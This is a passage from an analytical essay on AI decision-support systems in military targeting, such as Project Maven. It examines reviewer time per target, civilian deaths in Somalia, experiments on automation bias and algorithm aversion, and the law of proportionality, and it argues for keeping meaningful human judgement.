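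Difficult cases also leave less than the average time for the rest. At 1,000 items an hour, each of the 20 reviewers receives 50. If three of those need ten minutes each, the reviewer has half an hour left for the other 47, or about 38 seconds each. A conscientious officer who stops to investigate a doubtful building therefore has less time for every other item in the queue.

In 72 seconds an analyst can compare the yellow box with the picture, read the date on the image, look for a no-strike marking on the map and check the target against a second sensor. That isn't enough time to watch several hours of video to learn who goes in and out of a house, wait for a new satellite picture, or discover that a building's use has changed since the map was last updated, as had happened with the school that an American missile hit in Minab, Iran. Software could gather the video and flag conflicting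 records in advance, but the analyst would then be relying on the software's summary to check its recommendation.

The older process wasted a lot of time, so fewer minutes per target need not mean less thought. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before such tools his people spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, the 2,000 people in the Iraq cell would have done as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. If Maven removed all of the assembly work, 60 people could match the old cell without giving any target less attention. The exercises used 20, so on Cukor's figures either people spent at most a third as long analysing each target, or the software took over much of the analysis as well. His percentages are a rough recollection and may not fit that cell, but they suggest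 that people did less analysis as well as less clerical work.

A headquarters can gain time for careful review by sorting the items first. If the 20 reviewers divide up all 1,000 items and glance at each for ten seconds, they use 10,000 of their 72,000 seconds. The remaining 62,000 would give 100 items a little over ten minutes each. This is safe as long as the other 900 are held or dropped. Automatically approving the 900 with the highest confidence scores would save even more time, but nobody would examine them.

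A headquarters can use the same formula to limit the queue. If a proper check takes half an hour, 20 people can complete 40 checks an hour, so accepting 1,000 nominations an hour would leave 960 unchecked. It would be better to decide first how long a check should take, and then nominate only as many targets as the staff can check.

#### Who makes the final decision

Developers and officials stress that a person still decides. Burgos-Herrera, who works on such tools, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that they give a trained targeting officer better data, and that the decision is "fundamentally" one for a human. Stanley says Maven is built to amplify human judgement. Critics worry that approval could become "a mere formality", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

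One commander couldn't personally examine this many targets. At 1,000 an hour, each would get 3.6 seconds. Even at the pace of the first day in Iran, a commander who spent all 24 hours examining targets would have 86 seconds for each. Commanders therefore have to delegate the final decision to several officers or approve whole lists. A commander who approves a list of 200 targets has formally decided on all 200, but the judgement about each one came from whoever put it on the list. The commander can still ask useful questions, such as which targets rest on a single source and which a reviewer wanted to remove.

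### Civilian deaths in Somalia

There is little evidence on whether such systems protect civilians. The most direct attempt to find some is Shabibi's study of Somalia, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, partly from local reports. Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson, and Shabibi compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results from The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The last row below is calculated from those results.

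| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

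The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians may be partly chance. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in one period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) did in the other. If the underlying risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this large would occur roughly a quarter of the time.

A larger problem is that the rules also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without the software. The Intercept (2023) describes one strike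 under the looser rules in which an American task force mistook a woman and a child for an adult man. The rules had already changed in 2016, when the Obama administration broadened the authority to strike, as The War Horse recounts.

No one outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. Shabibi acknowledges that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. If the models did as badly in Somalia as they did in unfamiliar terrain, operators may have ignored them, and Maven would have made little difference. But the models may have done better there, because their developers first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

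The counts are open to dispute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, based on reports that Airwars considers fair or that US forces have confirmed. Shabibi's minimum for just four years is 104, so the study probably uses a broader standard of evidence. The before-and-after comparison can still be valid if the study used the same standard for both periods. US forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths over the whole campaign, far too few to reveal a trend.

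The study does not support the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, since deaths rose both in total and per strike. But it can't show that Maven contributed to the rise. A stronger test would compare strikes by the same units under the same rules, with and without the software.

Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". It offered no figures on Somalia, and The Intercept printed no response from the Pentagon. An earlier strike, in February 2024, killed a young man named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A CENTCOM spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that an internal investigation had found "no indication" that AI played a part in the targeting. The military also said it had no way of knowing whether AI had contributed to specific strikes, and if it keeps no record of that, the investigation's finding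 is weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

### The argument that faster targeting protects civilians

The military argues that AI can compensate for human weaknesses. An analyst in the fifteenth hour of watching video may miss children as well as missile launchers. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can go through large amounts of data faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. Commanders who once waited hours for satellite pictures now get them within minutes, with detections already marked, so they are less likely to strike a place where the situation has changed. Maven also shows civilians on the same map as the target, so an officer doesn't have to look for them in another system.

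Some people outside the armed forces share part of this hope. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties, but insists that humans should remain accountable. An article in Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and attributes mistaken strikes to a deeply flawed targeting process.

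These benefits are plausible, but their supporters have published few measurements of them. Stanley's statement gives figures for targets, users and speed, but none for misidentified targets or civilian deaths. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but supports this by describing the system's features and gives no error rates. Barisha also suggests that a military can find more vehicles without knowing who is in them.

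More civilians could die even as strikes become more accurate, if the number of strikes rises enough. Strikes in Somalia increased 2.4 times, so civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total at 25. If software lets a force strike ten times as many targets, deaths per strike must fall by 90% to keep the total from rising.

A defender of AI targeting could answer that political leaders decide how large a war is, and that it is fair to compare only the same strikes with and without the software. This answer is good when the list of targets already exists and the software only helps to check it, but weaker for Maven, because one of Maven's purposes is to find more targets. If Maven cut the time needed to prepare a target from two hours to ten minutes, a staff could use the 110 minutes saved to look for civilians and a second source, or to prepare eleven more targets.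 The argument that speed protects civilians depends on the staff using the time for those extra checks.

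## Checking a recommendation: automation bias and its opposite

A reviewer with enough time can still check a recommendation badly. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on a school bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. An error of omission is a failure to act because the software gave no warning. If the map shows no clinic near a target, an officer may not look for one, even though ambulances are visible in the video.

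The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that is correct or deserves more trust than it gets. An officer who overrules a correct warning that civilians are present can kill as many people as one who accepts a wrong target. Telling reviewers to distrust the software makes them less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

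During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the losses partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The crews' organisation had an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, so the operators' excessive trust in the system was at most one of several causes.

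In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it with their own judgement. The case is probably less clear, because the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The crew may have misread the data rather than distrusted it, in which case a clearer display would have helped more than greater trust in the system.

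No fixed level of trust in the automated data would have suited both crews, since relying on it more would probably have saved the passengers of Flight 655 and relying on it less would probably have saved the three airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) studies Army and Navy air-defence incidents alongside accidents with Tesla cars and airliners, and recommends countering the bias through training, design and organisational processes.

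### Why better software can be harder to check

People tend to check accurate software less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is probably because checking accurate software seldom turns up an error. If software is wrong three times in ten, a careful reviewer finds an error in about every third item. If it is wrong once in 200 and the reviewer handles 50 items a day, an error turns up about every four days, and the reviewer comes to see checking as a waste of time.

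More accurate software can still be safer, even if reviewers check it less carefully. The number of errors that get through is the number the software makes multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer misses 20% of them, so 10 get through. An improved version makes only 20 errors. If the reviewer now misses 40%, 8 get through, and the upgrade has helped. If the reviewer misses 60%, 12 get through, and the old version was safer. Testing the software without the reviewer would show the same improvement in both cases.

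### Identifying aircraft with unreliable advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants learned which features to look for and did five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback.
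2. In each of ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.
3. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.
4. Participants who had received advice could keep their first answer or change it.

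Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The rate was about three and a half percentage points higher in harder rounds. People least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 29% for people with some familiarity and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

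The right-hand end of that curve is based on few people. The average score on the study's index of AI background was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The curve also shows only how much people relied on AI, not how often that reliance led them to a wrong answer. The advice was right about half the time, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

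Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin distinguished good reliance on AI from bad. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

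| | Comparable public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct advice, as the researchers counted it | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. The adjusted rates count only rounds with wrong advice. If half of the advice was wrong, 143 is 18% of about 796 such rounds, and 20 is 8% of about 258. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI therefore makes little difference. A commander who wants to know how often a wrong recommendation would get past a reviewer should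 use the higher figures, which are about one in twelve for the cadets.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. About 258 of the cadets' rounds must have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean they rejected it 89% of the time. But the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of these rounds their first answer probably agreed with the advice. The count appears to include every round in which a participant received correct advice and didn't switch, even if their first answer was already correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. They conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups, but the counts don't establish this. A fair comparison would use only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the first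 answer.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is stronger, but it also has limits. Cadets have never commanded a unit in combat, and no lives depended on their answers in the study. Only 45% of the 529 invited took part. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people became much more used to AI in between. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

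It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the public, but once the researchers adjusted for other differences, AI background had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice. General military training, selection for the academy or motivation might explain the gap just as well. The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as after advice from an algorithm (6.5%). Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a readiness to follow any adviser, and replacing the software with an analyst wouldn't remove that readiness.

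### When the reviewer cannot see the evidence

People deferred to advice far more often in an experiment that removed the evidence before the advice arrived. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

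| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot that talked, and in 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. When the robot agreed with participants and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was random and gave them no information. Headquarters staff who treat a machine's agreement as confirmation could also become more confident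 without becoming more accurate.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested whether software labels affect decisions to shoot when people can also see the evidence themselves. 81 Australian cadets watched short films as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. In some films a person carried a gun, and in others a camera or phone. The researchers labelled these objects correctly, incorrectly or not at all, imitating software that recognises objects. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets correctly chose to shoot or hold fire. With 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the cadets knew in advance that labels might be wrong.

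These experiments differ in both their participants and their tasks, so comparing them can only suggest an explanation. The most plausible is that people defer when they have nothing else to go on. Holbrook and colleagues' participants who reversed their answers had been less confident beforehand than those who held firm (49% against 66% in the first experiment). An analyst looking at a yellow box around a truck in Maven is in much the same position as the Australian cadets. An analyst who sees only a name and a Lavender score, without the phone records behind it, is closer to Holbrook and colleagues' participants, so deference is a greater concern.

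The largest study of military personnel found aversion to AI recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments that tested the researchers' replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when a human intelligence officer, rather than the software, had supplied the information, especially when expected civilian harm was high. He found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

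Participants in those experiments preferred human officers to software as a source, which is a mistake only if the software deserved as much trust as the officers. The results don't rule out the hurried approvals in Gaza that sources described, because the participants had no target quota and no commander waiting for an answer.

Senior officers' stated attitudes are also cautious. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. It finds that their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In a related account for Brookings, a Washington think tank, Lushenko says nearly 100 officers each rated nine randomly assembled scenarios involving AI-enhanced military technologies. He calls the officers a convenience sample that does not represent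 the US military. These surveys show which features officers say they want, but an officer who asks for close human oversight in a questionnaire may still approve the fortieth target of a shift without checking it properly.

### Advice about what ought to happen

The aircraft, drone and rifle tasks all involve factual questions with right answers, so researchers can count mistakes. They have no such answer against which to check a recommendation to accept six civilian deaths for a delay of 15 hours. If an officer changes her mind after reading it, researchers can record the change but can't call it automation bias without first deciding what the officer should have chosen.

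*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing deference on a value question. In the study, 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanlike robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an invented war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would save every civilian but kill about 6 million people, compared with about 4 million deaths if all the civilians were sacrificed.

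After the cadets had chosen, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice, including 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%). The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with their original choice, and nearly all the others ended more protective of civilians than they had started.

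This is evidence that a machine's recommendation can move people on a value question about as much as a human's, but it is weaker evidence that they deferred to the machine. The advice drew attention to the lower total number of deaths, and a cadet may change his mind because he finds that a good reason. In fewer than 8% of the written explanations did cadets say they were simply following the adviser. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The study also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choice anyway. Because the advice to protect civilians always came second, nobody knows whether the reverse order would have left more cadets willing to sacrifice civilians.

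If the screen shows "recommended: approve" beside the estimate of deaths, the software may influence the value judgement as well as supply the estimate. A headquarters therefore can't assume that the judgement is independent just because a person makes it. Tossell and colleagues suggest showing competing values at the same time. For a strike, the screen could show the military gain and the expected deaths together, without a recommendation.

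### A thousand recommendations, two reviewers

Suppose software identifies 1,000 objects as military targets, and 50 of the identifications are wrong. A trusting reviewer rejects 20% of the wrong identifications and 2% of the correct ones. A sceptical reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. The table compares the results for each reviewer with the results if nobody checks the identifications.

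| | No check | Trusting reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors passed | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct advice lost | 0 | 19 | 190 |
| Total approved | 1,000 | 971 | 770 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 5.0% | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 95.0% | 94.1% | 80.0% |

If a headquarters judged its reviewers by the share of decisions they got right, it would conclude it should stop reviewing. That measure treats a wrongful strike and a missed target as equally bad. The commander in the launcher example thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad. On that weighting, the errors made with no check are as bad as 450 missed targets, compared with 379 for the trusting reviewer (40 × 9 + 19) and 280 for the sceptical one (10 × 9 + 190). The sceptical reviewer is the better of the two only for someone who thinks a wrongful strike is more than 5.7 times as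 bad as a missed target. So whether a reviewer is too trusting depends partly on a value judgement, which the commander should make before choosing or training reviewers.

Rejection rates alone don't show how good a reviewer is. The sceptical reviewer rejects 230 recommendations but is right to reject only 40 of them. A headquarters can measure both kinds of mistake by mixing in old cases whose correct answers investigators have since established, then counting how many wrong recommendations each reviewer accepts and how many correct ones each rejects.

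It also has to record why a reviewer rejected a recommendation. An officer may agree that a building is an enemy command post and still refuse the strike because twelve people live upstairs. A table like this one would count that refusal as a mistaken rejection of correct advice, and a supervisor might send the officer for training to reduce algorithm aversion. A form with separate boxes for "identification doubtful" and "strike not justified" would prevent this.

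### Checks and the evidence for them

Some checks only make reviewers more suspicious, which moves their results from the trusting column towards the sceptical one. Better checks help reviewers tell wrong advice from right. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors and rejected only 2% of the correct advice would let through 10 errors and lose 19 good recommendations. Commanders would prefer that result to either column.

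Recording one's own judgement before seeing the machine's isn't enough to prevent overtrust. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Since everyone recorded an answer first, the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred more otherwise. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced overtrust, and they suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or advice only on request. Recording a first answer also lets a supervisor count how often a reviewer switches and check whether the switches were right.

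Independent verification has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about the output and verify it independently. The contrast between the people who could still see the evidence and those who had to remember it also supports this. But the second source must actually be independent. If two sources are each wrong 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about one object in 400. If the second is a report based on the first system's output, both will be wrong about one object in 20, and the reviewer will feel more confident. Some proposed laws would require verification without AI.

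Displaying uncertainty can change how much people rely on advice. The West Point cadets switched to advice from a well-tested adviser nearly twice as often as to advice from one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), whereas comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the label did not indicate which advice was better. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, and would presumably have responded the same way to a vendor's exaggerated claim. A confidence figure is therefore useful only if somebody has checked it against known cases from where the unit is operating.

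Explanations can increase trust whether or not the advice deserves it. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between human and machine sources, and according to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. That is an improvement if people approved more sound recommendations without also approving more unsound ones. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Bombing makes civilians move too, so a reviewer who sees only "High score: frequent changes of address" could mistake displacement for a reason for suspicion. An explanation that includes the evidence against the recommendation gives the reviewer something to check.

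Training looks promising but is unproven. The cadets followed wrong advice less often, which is consistent with a benefit from military education, but nobody was randomly assigned to receive that education. Horowitz and Kahn's curve even suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm, by moving officers from the wary 19% towards the 29% who relied on AI most. Training should probably include practice on the actual system with its real mistakes, followed by a test that separately measures how often trainees accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

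None of these experiments tested review by two people. If two trusting reviewers work independently and either can reject a recommendation, they pass 32 of the 50 errors (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and reject about 38 correct recommendations. One sceptical reviewer catches more errors than the two of them together. Two sceptical reviewers pass only 2 errors but reject 342 correct recommendations. The calculation assumes that what misleads one reviewer doesn't mislead the other, which is optimistic when both look at the same blurred picture. If the second reviewer can also see that a colleague has approved, the number of errors passed may stay close to the 40 that one trusting reviewer passes. Two-person review halves the time for each check, so the second reviewer should at least decide before seeing the first one's answer, and should work from a different source where there is one.

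## Judging whether an action is justified

Even after reviewers have confirmed that the software identified a target correctly, and the estimates of success, delay and civilian deaths are as good as anyone can make them, somebody still has to decide whether the attack should happen. The law of armed conflict provides a test for this, proportionality, but it leaves much to judgement.

### What proportionality asks

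A commander who applies the rule has to settle four matters:

1. Precautions. These come first, and only the harm that remains after every feasible precaution goes into the proportionality test.
2. Expected civilian harm. This includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, as far as the commander can foresee them from the information available at the time.
3. Anticipated military advantage. It must be "concrete and direct", which the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I takes to mean substantial and relatively close. A hope that the enemy population will lose heart is unlikely to qualify.
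4. Whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. The treaty gives no number or ratio for this.

Software that estimates collateral damage helps with the second matter and part of the first, but it leaves much open. In 1999, NATO bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, killing an estimated 10 to 17 people. A committee later reviewed the air campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It considered the attack legally acceptable insofar as NATO aimed to disrupt a military communications network, but found the legal basis more debatable if the aim was to stop propaganda. A collateral damage estimate would have been the same for either aim, because the building, the bombs and the deaths were the same.

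The committee thought "excessive" was easy to apply only at the extremes. A commander may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In other cases, a commander has to weigh lives against military gains. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh these the same way, and thought that even commanders with different training and combat experience would sometimes disagree.

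It proposed leaving the relative values to the "reasonable military commander", meaning roughly a competent, trained commander who acts in good faith on the information reasonably available. Investigators therefore judge the decision by what the commander could have known before the attack. An attack that kills twenty people when a careful commander expected six is not necessarily unlawful, and a reckless attack does not become lawful because it happens to kill nobody.

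### Two commanders at the bridge

In the bridge example, the software estimates an 80% chance of success, a delay of 12 to 18 hours and six civilian deaths. If the reserve needs 16 more hours to reach the river, the chance that a strike gives it enough time is about 27%. Waiting until two in the morning would cut the expected deaths to one, so the commander has to consider that first. If a new drone pass shows that the whole brigade will be across before dusk, waiting is no longer practicable, and the commander must choose between striking now and not striking.

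One commander approves the strike. If the brigade crosses before the reserve arrives, a division will lose its main supply road and depend on a slower one for a week. She thinks a 27% chance of preventing this outweighs six expected deaths. A second commander has the same information but refuses, because he doesn't think a week of slow supplies is bad enough to justify killing six people at those odds.

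Both decisions could be lawful. Her approval is lawful if a reasonable commander could have made the same decision, which is arguable but plausible on these facts. His refusal doesn't have to meet that test, because the proportionality rule never requires a commander to attack. A superior may be angry with him for refusing a lawful strike, but he has not broken this rule. His refusal also doesn't show that her approval was unlawful.

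The commanders would have much less to argue about if the facts were different. If the reserve has already reached the river, it is hard to see how any reasonable commander could accept six deaths to destroy the bridge. If the reserve needs only 10 more hours, the chance of success is the full 80%, and the second commander might approve. The software would display six expected deaths in all of these cases.

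#### When the facts change after approval

The committee also examined an attack on a real bridge, in which at least ten people died. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a laser-guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train moved onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. According to NATO, the person guiding the bomb saw the train less than a second before impact. A critic's technical report suggested a longer warning, though the committee thought it was still under seven or eight seconds. The bridge remained standing, so the crew made a second pass and aimed at the other end. The train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit it as well.

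The committee members all agreed that the bridge was a legitimate target and that the first bomb gave no grounds for an investigation. They disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless, but agreed not to recommend investigating it either. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, explained that the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". Whoever approved the mission had presumably weighed the value of destroying the bridge against the expected harm. Once a burning train was on the bridge, that judgement was out of date and someone needed to make a new one. Software that sends an approved plan straight to the aircraft makes it easier to forget to reassess, so the approval should list the facts it depends on and lapse when one of them changes.

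#### Adding up many lawful strikes

Fast targeting creates a further difficulty because the rule applies to each attack separately. In the committee's view, a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because there are many of them. American forces averaged 300 strikes a day in Iran after the first day. At that rate, an expected toll of six civilians per strike would mean 1,800 civilian deaths a day, even if a reasonable commander could defend every strike. The committee accepted that somebody might weigh the total number of civilian victims against the goals of the campaign. Software can easily keep that running total, but someone senior to the officers who approve single strikes should decide when it is too high.

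### Relying on the estimate, or ignoring it

Before the first commander accepts the figure of six, she should be able to find out:

- What the figure includes. Many models leave out secondary explosions and longer-term effects, and a count of deaths leaves out injuries and damaged homes, which the law also covers.
- How old the population data is, and whether people have fled or arrived since.
- How earlier estimates turned out. If the software predicted 400 deaths over 200 strikes and investigators later found 600, she should read six as about nine.
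- How often the real toll fell outside the displayed range.
- What could make today unusual, such as a market or a funeral.

The record of earlier estimates is probably the most useful item and the hardest to get. It requires the force to investigate its own strikes and count the dead in the same way the software does. Without those investigations, the software will seem accurate even if its estimates are badly wrong.

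The second commander needs to know less, because he will still refuse if the true figure is nine, whereas the first commander might have to change her mind. In general, the quality of an estimate matters more when a commander uses it to justify killing people than when a commander holds fire because of it.

Ignoring the estimate could be unreasonable, because a commander who won't look at a relevant figure knows less than a reasonable commander would. H. W. Meerveld and colleagues argue more broadly, in *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023), that militaries cannot responsibly ignore the opportunities AI offers across the whole decision process. But a commander can consider an estimate without accepting it. If the software estimates six deaths and live video shows 40 people on the bridge, the commander should reject the estimate. If it estimates 25 deaths, she needs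 a good reason to assume that nobody will be there.

The ICRC warns that when a system combines several analyses into one output, the user may be left to decide only whether to trust the system. A screen that reads "strike recommended" would put both commanders at the bridge in this position. They could follow the recommendation or reject it, but they wouldn't know that their disagreement was about the value of a supply road.

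### The case against delegating the judgement

The ICRC argues on moral as well as legal grounds that people cannot hand the judgement of what is excessive to a program. In its view, only human beings are moral agents, so only they can bear ethical responsibilities, however sophisticated the software becomes. It therefore asks for systems that let users understand and challenge the output, compare it with another source and take time to deliberate.

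In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025) objects particularly to turning proportionality into numbers. Dorsey argues that decision-support systems continue a longer trend of translating legal and ethical judgements into statistical models. For example, the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System in the Vietnam War to score villages on enemy presence and government control. The scores looked precise, but the inputs were subjective and sometimes manipulated. Dorsey expects an early casualty estimate to anchor the commander's later judgement, as casualty ceilings may already do. Dorsey also expects commanders who keep following recommendations to lose the ability to judge without them.

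Formal approval by a person may not be enough to prevent this. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that software that identifies, selects and nominates targets is commonly described as a mere aid, but can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions.

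Some of Dorsey's argument rests on her claim that algorithmic systems lack the flexibility for moral deliberation or for understanding ambiguity. This part is the most likely to become outdated. Language models already write planning briefs from contradictory documents, though with many omissions, and one could certainly write a page on whether six deaths are excessive. If that page is poor now, a model may be able to write a good one next year. Three other arguments would still apply to a machine that reasoned well.

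#### Goods that share no scale

Software that ranks options by a single score needs a common unit for lives and military gains. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a sign that two goods lack one. Suppose a commander thinks that neither striking a bridge nor holding fire is better. If the expected deaths from the strike then fall from six to five, the strike is better than it was, but she may still think that neither option is better. Had the two been equal, this improvement would have made the strike the better choice. In that case they weren't equal, and the software has no accurate number to assign.

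A commander has to choose, and her choices over many cases will imply a rate of exchange between the considerations she weighs, as a threshold does. That rate would describe what she did, but it wouldn't show that she had been measuring something. When the reasons don't determine an answer, she also commits herself to one by choosing, and has to stand by it afterwards. This seems a good reason for a human to make the choice, though it doesn't prove that the human will choose better.

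#### Deferring on a moral question

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that moral beliefs differ from beliefs about the weather, which people routinely take from a forecast without understanding the meteorology. She gives the example of a woman who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so. The woman's belief may be correct, but she doesn't grasp the reasons for it, so she can't justify it to others or work out what follows in a new case. A commander who refuses to strike a bridge only because a decision-support system labels the strike "disproportionate" is in the same position, and he will have to consult the system again when the next bridge has a hospital beside it.

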